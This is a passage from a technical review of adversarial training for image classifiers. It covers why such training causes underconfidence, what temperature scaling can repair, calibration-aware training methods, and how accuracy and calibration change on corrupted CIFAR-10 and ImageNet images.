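Adversarial training lowers confidence because it trains a model on images that are harder to classify than the test images. The attack moves each training image towards a wrong class, so the classes overlap more in training than they do among unaltered images. A model that learns the right confidence for the altered images will be underconfident on the unaltered ones. Temperature scaling can correct much of this underconfidence, but the correction may no longer be accurate when the data change.

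### A worked example with two classes

Take an invented case in which a classifier sees a single number x and chooses between two equally common classes. In the positive class, x follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean +μ and variance σ². In the negative class the mean is −μ and the variance is the same. The correct log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities, follow from Bayes' rule:

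$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=\frac{(x+\mu)^2-(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2\mu x}{\sigma^2}$$

With enough data, standard training finds exactly this function. Now let an adversary move every training point by up to ε. The model's log-odds rise with x, so the most damaging move is to shift positive examples down by ε and negative examples up by ε. The model then sees two Gaussians with means ±(μ − ε), and as long as ε is smaller than μ, the best log-odds it can learn are

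$$\frac{2(\mu-\varepsilon)x}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose that μ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.25. At x = 1, the correct log-odds are 2, which is a probability of 0.88. The adversarially trained model gives log-odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 0.82. Its log-odds are 1 − ε/μ = 0.75 times the correct value at every x, so temperature scaling with T = 0.75 corrects them exactly. Increasing the budget to ε = 0.5 lowers the model's probability at x = 1 to 0.73, and the correction then needs T = 0.5.

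Both models choose the positive class whenever x is above zero, so they make the same predictions and have the same accuracy. Only their confidence differs. The table shows what happens with ε = 0.25 when the test data stay the same, when the class means move closer together and when they move further apart:

| Means of the test data | Accuracy of both models | Mean confidence, standard training | Mean confidence, adversarial training |
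|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 (no shift) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| ±0.75 (harder) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| ±1.25 (easier) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Without a shift, the standard model is perfectly calibrated and the adversarially trained one is underconfident by about 4 percentage points. When the means shrink to ±0.75, the adversarially trained model is perfectly calibrated and the standard one is overconfident by about 4 points. When they grow to ±1.25, both are underconfident, the standard model by about 3 points and the adversarially trained one by about 7. So the same mechanism can harm or help calibration, depending on the shift. The match at ±0.75 is perfect only because this shift moves the classes exactly as the adversary did. If the means shrank less, the adversarially trained model would be somewhat underconfident, and if they shrank more, it would be overconfident too.

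The example leaves out three important features of real networks:

- Adversarial training usually costs accuracy, whereas here it costs none. Lower accuracy by itself calls for lower confidence, so only the part of the fall in confidence that goes beyond the fall in accuracy is miscalibration.
- With many classes, the adversary can choose which wrong class to push an image towards.
- In a non-linear network, the same budget can barely affect one image and completely change the output for another, so confidence doesn't shrink by one constant factor.

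### Underconfidence in real networks

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, derive the same tendency without assuming Gaussian data. Suppose that an image belongs to class A with true probability z and to class B otherwise, and that the model gives class A a probability of α. Suppose also that an attack can lower the probability of the correct class by β, whichever class that is. The average loss under attack is then

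$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and it is smallest when

$$\alpha = z-\beta(2z-1)$$

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model's optimal output is 0.82. The formula is equivalent to α = (1 − 2β)z + 2β × ½, a weighted average of the true probability and ½. The more an attack can change the output, the more weight ½ gets. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between attacker and model. The proof also treats β as fixed, although β depends on the model, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

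They then tested 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench with a signed version of ECE, which keeps the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy. Positive values mean underconfidence. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the text and the results fit this reading.) On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 7 of the 8 ImageNet models were underconfident. The average was 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.12 on ImageNet. The ImageNet result adds the direction of the miscalibration, which the score used by Hesse and colleagues did not show.

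The Gaussian example would predict the smaller ImageNet average, because the ImageNet models had a budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255. But the two datasets differ in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence. The training recipe also matters a lot. A ResNet-50 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 without extra data had a signed error of 0.09, while a ResNet-18 from a method built around stronger data augmentation had 0.39. Ledda and colleagues tested no standard models, so their experiment shows that robust models tend to be underconfident but can't show how much of this comes from adversarial training.

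The measurements by Croce and colleagues, in which most robust models needed a temperature below one, fit the same explanation. Among the ℓ2 models, the only overconfident ones besides the standard model came from methods that maximise the distance to the decision boundary, one by Ding and colleagues and one by Rony and colleagues. If underconfidence comes from fitting labels on images moved by a fixed amount, these models are the least likely to be underconfident, though two methods are weak evidence.

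Croce and colleagues also measured how sharply the outputs of networks with the same architecture change within the allowed set around an image. The standard model changed most sharply at every layer. In the Gaussian example, too, adversarial training reduces the slope of the log-odds, from 2 to 1.5. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, explain why a limit on this slope leads to underconfidence. They study networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the logits can change per unit of change in the image:

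$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

If two images of different classes lie close together, a network with a small L can't be highly confident about both, however long it trains, because its output can only change gradually between them. Adversarial training penalises steep changes near the training images without explicitly limiting L, so a similar effect is plausible.

### What temperature scaling can repair

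For the hospital team, fitting a temperature to the hardened classifier would be a sensible first step. Chiron and colleagues show that it doesn't weaken guaranteed robustness. The guaranteed radius, within which no change to an image can alter a correct prediction, is

$$R=\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where the margin is the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. Dividing the logits by T divides both the margin and L by T, so R stays the same.

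Croce and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature only partly corrects confidence in real networks. One possible reason follows from Ledda and colleagues' formula. When β = 0.1, restoring a true probability of 0.7 requires a temperature of 0.78, but restoring one of 0.99 requires a temperature of 0.46, so no single temperature restores both. In a real network, β also differs between images.

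A more serious problem is that fitting T on the original data can leave the model overconfident after a distribution shift. In the Gaussian example, T = 0.75 makes the adversarially trained model identical to the standard one. It is then calibrated on the original data but, like the standard model, becomes overconfident by 4 points when the classes move closer together. Similarly, if the hospital team fits T on scans from its own clinics, the model may be overconfident at a new clinic with poorer images. Refitting T on labelled scans from the new clinic would avoid this, if the team can get them.

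Low confidence also gives some protection against attacks meant to make a model overconfident. When Ledda and colleagues altered images within the usual perturbation budgets to raise the models' confidence, only 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 4 of the 8 ImageNet models were overconfident on average. A temperature below one would also raise confidence on attacked images, so a team worried about such attacks may prefer to leave some underconfidence and lower the confidence threshold for human review instead.

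### Training methods that aim at calibration as well

Several groups have tried changing the training instead of correcting the model afterwards. Nearly all of their evidence comes from small images, mostly from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

#### Lower confidence only on attacked images

Plain adversarial training asks for full confidence in the correct class everywhere within the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, drop this demand. In their method, CCAT, half of each batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels. For the other half, an attack looks for the change δ that makes the model most confident in any wrong class, and the model trains on the altered image with a softened label:

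$$\tilde{y}=\lambda\,y+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Here y is the original label, with probability 1 on the correct class, K is the number of classes, and ρ sets how quickly the target moves away from y as the change to the image grows. With ten classes and ρ = 10, a change of one tenth of the budget lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to about 0.41. At the full budget, the target is 0.1 for every class. In use, the model rejects any input on which its confidence falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

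They illustrate why this can preserve accuracy with a problem that has only two possible inputs, 0 and ε, one in each class. An adversary can move each input onto the other, so plain adversarial training trains the model toward both labels at both points. The best model then always predicts the more common class and gets the rarer one wrong. CCAT instead trains the model to assign equal probability to both classes on the moved inputs, so the labels of the clean inputs decide the prediction and the model can get both right.

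Stutz and colleagues report better clean accuracy than plain adversarial training, and better robustness to kinds of attack that the model never met in training. The word "calibrated" in the title refers mainly to low confidence on attacked images. For calibration in the usual sense, there is a test by another group, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. They trained CCAT and several alternatives with the same architecture and settings, and measured ECE on clean test images:

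| Method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| CCAT | 2.37% | 7.95% |
| Standard training with temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Label smoothing (the same softened label for every image) | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels) | 0.78% | 1.69% |
| Qin and colleagues' method | 0.64% | 2.27% |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT was about as well calibrated as standard training, and on CIFAR-100 it was somewhat worse. Both results are much better than the average ECE of 21% that Croce and colleagues found for ℓ∞ models, so training on adversarial examples doesn't have to cause severe underconfidence on clean images. However, Qin and colleagues didn't include plain adversarial training, so their table doesn't show how much CCAT improves on it. CCAT is designed to reject an attacked scan and send it to a physician,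 whereas plain adversarial training is designed to classify the scan correctly.

#### Soften the labels of easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues based their method on a pattern they observed in standard models. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the models were most overconfident on the images easiest to attack and almost perfectly calibrated on the hardest. The trend was similar on ImageNet, except that the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated.

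They therefore sort the training images into ten groups in the same way and soften the labels by a different amount s in each group r:

$$\tilde{y}_r=(1-s_r)\,y+\frac{s_r}{K}$$

After every pass through the training data, the algorithm compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on each group of validation images that are equally easy to attack. If confidence is too high, the algorithm lowers the target probability of the correct class for that group in proportion to the gap, and if confidence is too low, it raises the target.

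This resembles adversarial training in Ledda and colleagues' formula, where the model's probability is also a mixture of the truth and a guess, with more of the guess for images that are easy to attack. But in adversarial training, the strength of the attack determines how much of the guess is mixed in, and nothing adjusts that amount to make confidence match accuracy. Qin and colleagues' method adjusts the labels until confidence matches accuracy. On clean images, it lowered ECE from 2.49% to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.11% to 2.27% on CIFAR-100. It also lowered ECE on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, it trains only on clean images, so it isn't a form of adversarial training, and Qin and colleagues don't present it as a defence against attacks.

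#### Train on correct but unsure predictions

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, target underconfidence directly. Their attack looks for a small change N that makes the model unsure while its prediction stays correct. It does this by minimising the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one against the correct label y and one against a uniform guess:

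$$\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x+N),\,y\right)+w\,\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x+N),\,\tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

With ten classes and w = 5, the lowest possible value gives the correct class a probability of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.08. In one of their examples, a standard ImageNet classifier correctly recognised a Samoyed dog both before and after the attack, but its confidence fell from 40.1% to 2.3%. Cheng and colleagues add images attacked in this way to the training data with their correct labels, and combine this with ordinary adversarial training.

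The April 2025 preprint claims that the combination produces a robust and well-calibrated model, but its evidence is weak. Most of the experiments use one small network on CIFAR-10, and the tables meant to compare the methods on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet are empty. There is also reason to doubt that the method would counteract the underconfidence of adversarial training, because both attacks lower the probability of the correct class when the model already classifies an image correctly. The inverse attack only aims to stop before the prediction changes.

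#### Adjust the slope during training

LiST, which Chiron and colleagues published in July 2026, doesn't train on attacked images at all. It builds a bound on the Lipschitz constant L into the network, which guarantees some robustness, and searches for the value of L at which the network needs no temperature scaling. After each pass e through the training data, the algorithm fits the best temperature T* on held-out data and updates the bound:

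$$L_{e+1}=\frac{L_e}{T^*_e}$$

The algorithm tightens the bound when the network is overconfident (T* above one) and loosens it when the network is underconfident, until T* reaches one. It then fixes L and adds the held-out data to the training set. The loss is cross-entropy, except that it subtracts a constant from the logit of the correct class, which forces the network to keep a larger margin. Developers can vary this constant to trade accuracy against robustness.

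The best value of L has to be found by training several networks, because it can't be calculated from the temperature of one. When Chiron and colleagues trained a network with L = 1, temperature scaling multiplied its logits by about 1.85, but among networks trained with different bounds, the best calibrated had an L of about 32, not 1.85. A looser bound lets the network learn different features and become more accurate, so the right level of confidence changes too. Chiron and colleagues tested LiST on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and report that the networks were calibrated without correction and competitive with other methods in accuracy and robustness.

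#### Keep the evidence stable under attack

EV-AT, also from July 2026, is the method that gave Sournac and colleagues the best ranking of right and wrong predictions in their benchmark. The network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class c, and the class probabilities are

$$p_c=\frac{e_c+1}{\sum_k (e_k+1)}$$

With three classes and evidence of 7, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.73. With a tenth of that evidence, its probability is only 0.45, so weak evidence automatically means low confidence. The loss has two terms. The first rewards evidence for the correct class on clean images and penalises evidence for the others. The second compares the logarithms of $e_c+1$, where $e_c$ is the evidence for class $c$, between each clean image and an attacked copy chosen to maximise the difference. If no logarithm changes by more than $r$, no class probability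 changes by more than a factor of $e^{2r}$.

The gains in the benchmark also held for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Averaged over clean and attacked images, EV-AT had an accuracy of 82.96% and an AUGRC of 2.49% (lower is better), compared with 81.37% and 3.56% for IKL-AT. But EV-AT's improvement in ranking depends on weight perturbations taken from AT-AWP. In an experiment with one kind of data augmentation, EV-AT's AUGRC was 6.67% with these perturbations and 8.21% without them, which is worse than the 7.93% of plain adversarial training. Adding the perturbations to plain adversarial training in the same setting raised its AUGRC to 8.41%, so the benefit seems to come from combining them with the rest of EV-AT.

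Sournac and colleagues tested EV-AT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including corrupted versions of both. They mainly measured accuracy and ranking, not ECE, so a developer who needs confidence scores to match accuracy would have to check calibration separately and might still need temperature scaling.

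## Does adversarial training help on corrupted images?

With a small perturbation budget, adversarial training clearly raises accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, published results range from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of ten. The effect depends heavily on the type of corruption. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained models are far more accurate than standard models on noisy images, but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. Adversarial training also improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but not reliably on the ImageNet subset. Nearly all of these results date from 2019 to 2021 and come from convolutional networks.

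### Opposite results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Common corruptions usually change an image much more than an attacker may, so it isn't obvious why training against tiny changes should help at all. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a reason for the case of random noise. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong predictions is flat near some image, and that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes the model err with probability μ, where μ is below one half. The distance from the image to the nearest error is then

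$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, d is about 2.33σ. If adversarial training moves the boundary from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2, the noise level that causes 1% errors doubles, from σ = 0.043 to σ = 0.086. On a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 pixel values, noise at these two levels has a typical ℓ2 length of 2.4 and 4.8. So a small gain in distance to the boundary can protect against random changes more than twenty times as long.

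Real decision boundaries aren't flat, but Ford and colleagues found that this prediction held approximately for most test images. The adversarially trained model deviated from it the most. Its errors were farther from the test images than its performance in noise would suggest, so it gained less protection against noise than against attacks.

They then tested the public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues on 15 types of corruption, leaving out Gaussian noise. It averaged 80.9% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a standard model. The gains were largest for glass blur, where accuracy rose from 51.1% to 80.2%, and for shot noise, where it rose from 59.3% to 82.8%. But accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.7% on fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% on low contrast. At the highest severity, it fell from 76.6% to 44.2% on fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% on low contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already concluded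 that robustness tests need a diverse set of corruptions, after a different method failed on unseen kinds of noise.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained model was less accurate than the standard model even in Gaussian noise (78.2% against 96.9%). The images are nearly black and white, so a model can resist small ℓ∞ changes by applying a threshold to each pixel. Ford and colleagues argue that this violates the assumption of a flat boundary and so breaks the link between resisting attacks and resisting noise.

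They couldn't test ImageNet because no robust ImageNet model was publicly available. A year later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested models that other groups had since released. The results on ImageNet-C were much worse:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on all corruptions | Accuracy without the noise types |
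|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Standard | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| AlexNet | Standard | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| AlexNet | Universal adversarial | 22.2% | 23.1% |

Both ResNets lost ten points, again with especially large drops on fog and contrast. Universal adversarial training, in which a single change has to fool the model on all images, raised AlexNet's average by a point, but only because of gains on the noise types.

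Some of the loss probably comes from adversarial training lowering accuracy in general. In a separate test on clean images, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for the standard one. A model that is about 15 points less accurate on clean images will usually do worse on corrupted ones too.

### Why noise and fog have opposite effects

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the pattern by the spatial frequencies that each corruption affects. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across large areas, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies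 equally, so it adds far more fine detail than an image normally has. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies. Fog alters large areas, and lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the image's average, so the change has the same mix of frequencies as the image.

Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a model rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. This would help when a corruption damages fine detail and hurt when it damages the broad structure that the model now depends on. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 in several ways:

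- They added one wave at a time to the test images, always with an ℓ2 length of 4. The standard model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model was much more robust to high frequencies and somewhat less robust to the lowest.
- They added random noise with an ℓ2 length of 8, filtered to contain only certain frequencies. For noise in the narrowest low-frequency band, the standard model had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. For high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained model was far better.
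- They trained a network without any attacks, but with a filter in front of it that removed high frequencies. Compared with the standard model, its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur, and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast.

The third test is the most convincing because it changes only which frequencies the network can use and still produces a similar pattern of gains and losses.

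The frequency explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average frequency content as fog and trained a model on it. The model's accuracy on the most severe fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard model, though it should have been higher than the standard model's if only frequency content mattered. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies because they make up little of an image, but can't ignore low frequencies without losing most of it.

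It is also unclear how well the explanation fits ImageNet, where Yin and colleagues had no adversarially trained model to test. It predicts better accuracy on noise, but the two averages that Rusak and colleagues report for each model imply that accuracy across the three noise types fell from about 27% to 17.5% for ResNet-50 and by about two points for ResNet-152. The loss of clean accuracy may have outweighed any benefit from ignoring fine detail. The effect may also depend on the dataset. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity using the Fourier transform of a model's gradient with respect to its input. They found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on the dataset and the architecture as well as the training method.

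#### How the average can change the conclusion

Because gains and losses occur side by side, the overall result depends on how a study averages them. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%. But it also worsened the mean corruption error (mCE), a common alternative, from 100 to 108. This score divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of a baseline model and then averages the ratios:

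$$\mathrm{mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

Here $E_{k,s}$ is the error rate on corruption $k$ at severity $s$, $f$ is the model, and $f_0$ is the baseline, which in this case is the standard model. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

The ratios give a lot of weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well. When Yin and colleagues brightened the images, the error rate was 5.1% for the standard model and 13.0% for the adversarially trained one, a ratio of 2.55. On glass blur, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. The 23-point gain on glass blur outweighs the 8-point loss on brightness in average accuracy, but the loss counts for more in mCE. Fog, with a ratio of 2.73, has a similar effect. Without brightness and fog, the mCE would be 84, and adversarial training would look helpful on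 both measures. Average accuracy is the better guide for someone who expects to meet all the corruptions equally often, because it reflects the total number of mistakes.

The apparent harm also depends on the choice of standard model. Yin and colleagues appear to have tested the same adversarially trained model as Ford and colleagues, since the accuracies in the two papers are almost identical on every corruption. On low contrast, that model scored 77.0% in both papers, but the standard model scored 92.2% in one and 82.3% in the other. Adversarial training therefore appears to lower accuracy by about 15 points in the first comparison and 5 in the second.

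### Accuracy at different budgets

Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated adversarial training because they used models whose budgets suited defence against attacks. They trained their own models with a range of budgets, mostly using the small ResNet-18 network. On CIFAR-10-C, standard training reached 74.6% accuracy. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. Their explanation is that larger budgets reduce accuracy on clean images, which eventually reduces accuracy on corrupted images too.

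At 8/255, their result also differs in sign from that of Ford and colleagues, who found a gain of almost five points on the same dataset. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. The two groups also averaged over slightly different sets of corruptions.

Their results for ℓ2 budgets show how differently the corruptions respond:

| ℓ2 budget | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
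|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 47.1% | 56.6% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 62.7% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 80.8% | 65.9% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 81.6% | 71.5% | 59.3% | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 81.5% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
| 1.0 | 78.4% | 76.7% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

Accuracy on fog and low contrast falls with every increase in the budget, so choosing a small budget limits the harm, but even the smallest one lowers accuracy. For most other corruptions, accuracy rises and then falls as the budget grows, and the best budget varies by corruption. In the full results, it is about 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

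At a budget of 0.1, about two thirds of the average gain comes from the three noise types, which make up a fifth of the benchmark. Accuracy rises by about 29 points on those three and by less than 4 on the other twelve corruptions. A hospital whose new scanners produce grainy images would have more reason to expect a benefit than one whose scanners produce washed-out images, though none of these experiments used medical scans.

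The best budgets for corruptions are also much smaller than those developers use for security. The ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one, and the ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is a fifth. If the hospital team needs protection against attacks of the usual size, it can't assume it will also get the gains Kireev and colleagues found at 1/255.

A larger network, WRN-28-10, gave similar results. Ford and colleagues had used the same type of network. With the best budget for each norm, adversarial training raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 75.6% to 84.8% for ℓ∞ and 85.5% for ℓ2.

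One variant, AdvProp, avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss on fog. It trains on both clean and adversarial images, with separate normalisation layers for each, and uses only the layers for clean images at test time. With ResNet-18, its accuracy was 88.2% on fog, almost the same as with standard training, and 82.9% on average. It still lost about eight points on low contrast.

### A much smaller gain on ImageNet-100

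Kireev and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet at full image size. They chose this subset because training models with many different budgets on all of ImageNet would have cost too much. The table shows the results with the best budget for each norm:

| | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet-100, standard | ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | ImageNet-100, ℓ2 |
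|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.1% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 74.6% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 47.5% | 47.7% | 48.4% |
| ECE on corrupted images | 16.6% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 9.4% |
| The same after temperature scaling | 11.3% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 10.9% | 6.5% |

Kireev and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.9 points on ImageNet-100. With ℓ∞ training, the gains were 8.1 and 0.2 points. The gains on ImageNet-100 are small enough to be partly or wholly due to chance. The team repeated only one method with different random seeds, on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

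The way they chose the budget also made them unlikely to report a loss. They trained models with several budgets and reported the one with the highest accuracy on corrupted images. For ℓ∞ training on ImageNet-100, the smallest budget was 0.01/255, barely different from standard training. If adversarial training only did harm, they would tend to pick a tiny budget and report almost no change. Their result is therefore compatible with the ten-point losses that Rusak and colleagues found in models with budgets chosen for other purposes.

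Kireev and colleagues chose the budget using the test corruptions, which could have inflated the results. To check, they chose it again using four other corruptions. The budgets were the same in every case except ℓ∞ training on ImageNet-100, where accuracy on the test corruptions stayed at 47.7%.

On ImageNet-100, ℓ2 training slightly lowered accuracy on mild corruption but raised it on severe corruption, for a small average gain. At the lowest severity, accuracy fell from 70.9% with standard training to 70.1% with ℓ2 training. At the highest, it rose from 25.4% to 27.9%. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training raised accuracy at every severity, from 87.6% to 91.1% at the lowest and from 57.9% to 71.8% at the highest.

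Kireev and colleagues also tested the ImageNet-100 models on three other test sets. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, accuracy fell from 5.9% to 5.0% with ℓ∞ training and 5.5% with ℓ2 training. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions, accuracy was 33.2% for all three models. On images repainted in the style of artworks, it rose from 16.6% to 18.1% with ℓ∞ training and 17.7% with ℓ2 training. The researchers had chosen the perturbation budgets for corrupted images, so other budgets might do better on these sets.

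### Calibration on corrupted images

Kireev and colleagues claim in their abstract that adversarial training with a suitable budget improves both accuracy and calibration on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 this is true for both norms, before and after temperature scaling. On ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ training made calibration worse, raising ECE from 10.0% to 12.4% before scaling and from 6.4% to 10.9% after. ℓ2 training lowered ECE slightly before scaling, from 10.0% to 9.4%, but was no better than standard training after. The claim therefore holds for one of the two datasets, and two datasets are too few to tell which of their many differences explains the mixed results.

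For CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues also compared ECE on clean and corrupted images:

| Training | ECE on clean images | ECE on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 3.7% | 10.5% |

Adversarial training slightly harmed calibration on clean images but helped considerably on corrupted ones. The harm was far smaller than in the RobustBench models, where Croce and colleagues found an average ECE of 21%. Those models were underconfident, whereas all of Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models were overconfident on clean images, where they needed a temperature above 1. With such small perturbation budgets, the reduction in confidence illustrated by the Gaussian example seems too weak to cancel the usual overconfidence of neural networks.

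Lower confidence probably doesn't explain the improvement in calibration on corrupted images either. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. This would put mean confidence on CIFAR-10-C at about 91% for standard training, 93.5% for ℓ∞ training and 94% for ℓ2 training. The adversarially trained models would have been slightly more confident than the standard one, and better calibrated only because they were more accurate. That would also help to explain the results on ImageNet-100, where accuracy hardly rose and so could do little to improve calibration.

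#### Low ECE from near-uniform predictions

At larger budgets, ECE can fall because predictions become less informative. Kireev and colleagues found that ECE on CIFAR-10-C tended to keep falling as the ℓ∞ budget grew, although accuracy was highest at around 1/255. They note that this is to be expected, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, such a classifier always has a confidence of 0.1 and is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero even though its predictions are no better than guessing.

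A model can benefit without going that far. A hypothetical standard model with 75% accuracy and 91% mean confidence on corrupted images has an ECE of 16% if it is overconfident throughout. Adversarial training with a large budget might lower its accuracy to 74% and its mean confidence to 78%. Its ECE would then be only about 4%, even though it makes slightly more mistakes. As in the Gaussian example, this improvement in calibration would depend on the severity of the shift.

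Flatter predictions lower ECE only while confidence is above accuracy. A model is badly underconfident if it gives all classes nearly equal probabilities but still usually ranks the correct one first, as the RobustBench model with an ECE of 70% does.

#### Recalibration before a shift

A result from Kireev and colleagues suggests that real models can have the same problem as the Gaussian example, in which a temperature fitted on the original data left the model overconfident after a shift. They evaluated another group's ImageNet-100 model, trained with Fast PAT, a form of adversarial training that uses a neural network to limit how different the altered image looks from the original. Temperature scaling raised the model's ECE on corrupted images from 8.0% to 12.7%, probably because the model was underconfident on clean images, so scaling raised its confidence. Scaling lowered the ECE of every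 other ImageNet-100 model in the comparison that didn't use AugMix, a data augmentation method.

More recent work suggests that methods other than adversarial training also show the trade-off seen in the CIFAR-10 results. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight datasets with realistic shifts, including a change of mammography scanner. They didn't test adversarial training, but found that methods that improve calibration under shift often worsen it on the original data. They also warn that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold for realistic shifts, so the CIFAR-10-C results may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in a new clinic.

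The most effective remedy Roschewitz and colleagues found for single models was to add a small number of images unrelated to the task to the recalibration data. The hospital team could try this without labelled scans from the new clinic, but would have to check that it also works for an adversarially trained classifier.

### Comparison with data augmentation

For a developer who cares only about corruptions, adversarial training isn't the best method available. Kireev and colleagues compared it with AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, and tested the two together. For the combination they used their own variant of adversarial training, RLAT, which perturbs the network's internal features as well as the image:

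| Training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | ImageNet-100-C accuracy | ImageNet-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 adversarial | 83.4% | 10.5% | 48.4% | 9.4% |
| RLAT | 84.1% | 9.9% | 48.8% | 9.1% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 6.9% | 52.3% | 7.5% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 88.5% | 4.5% | 54.8% | 4.7% |
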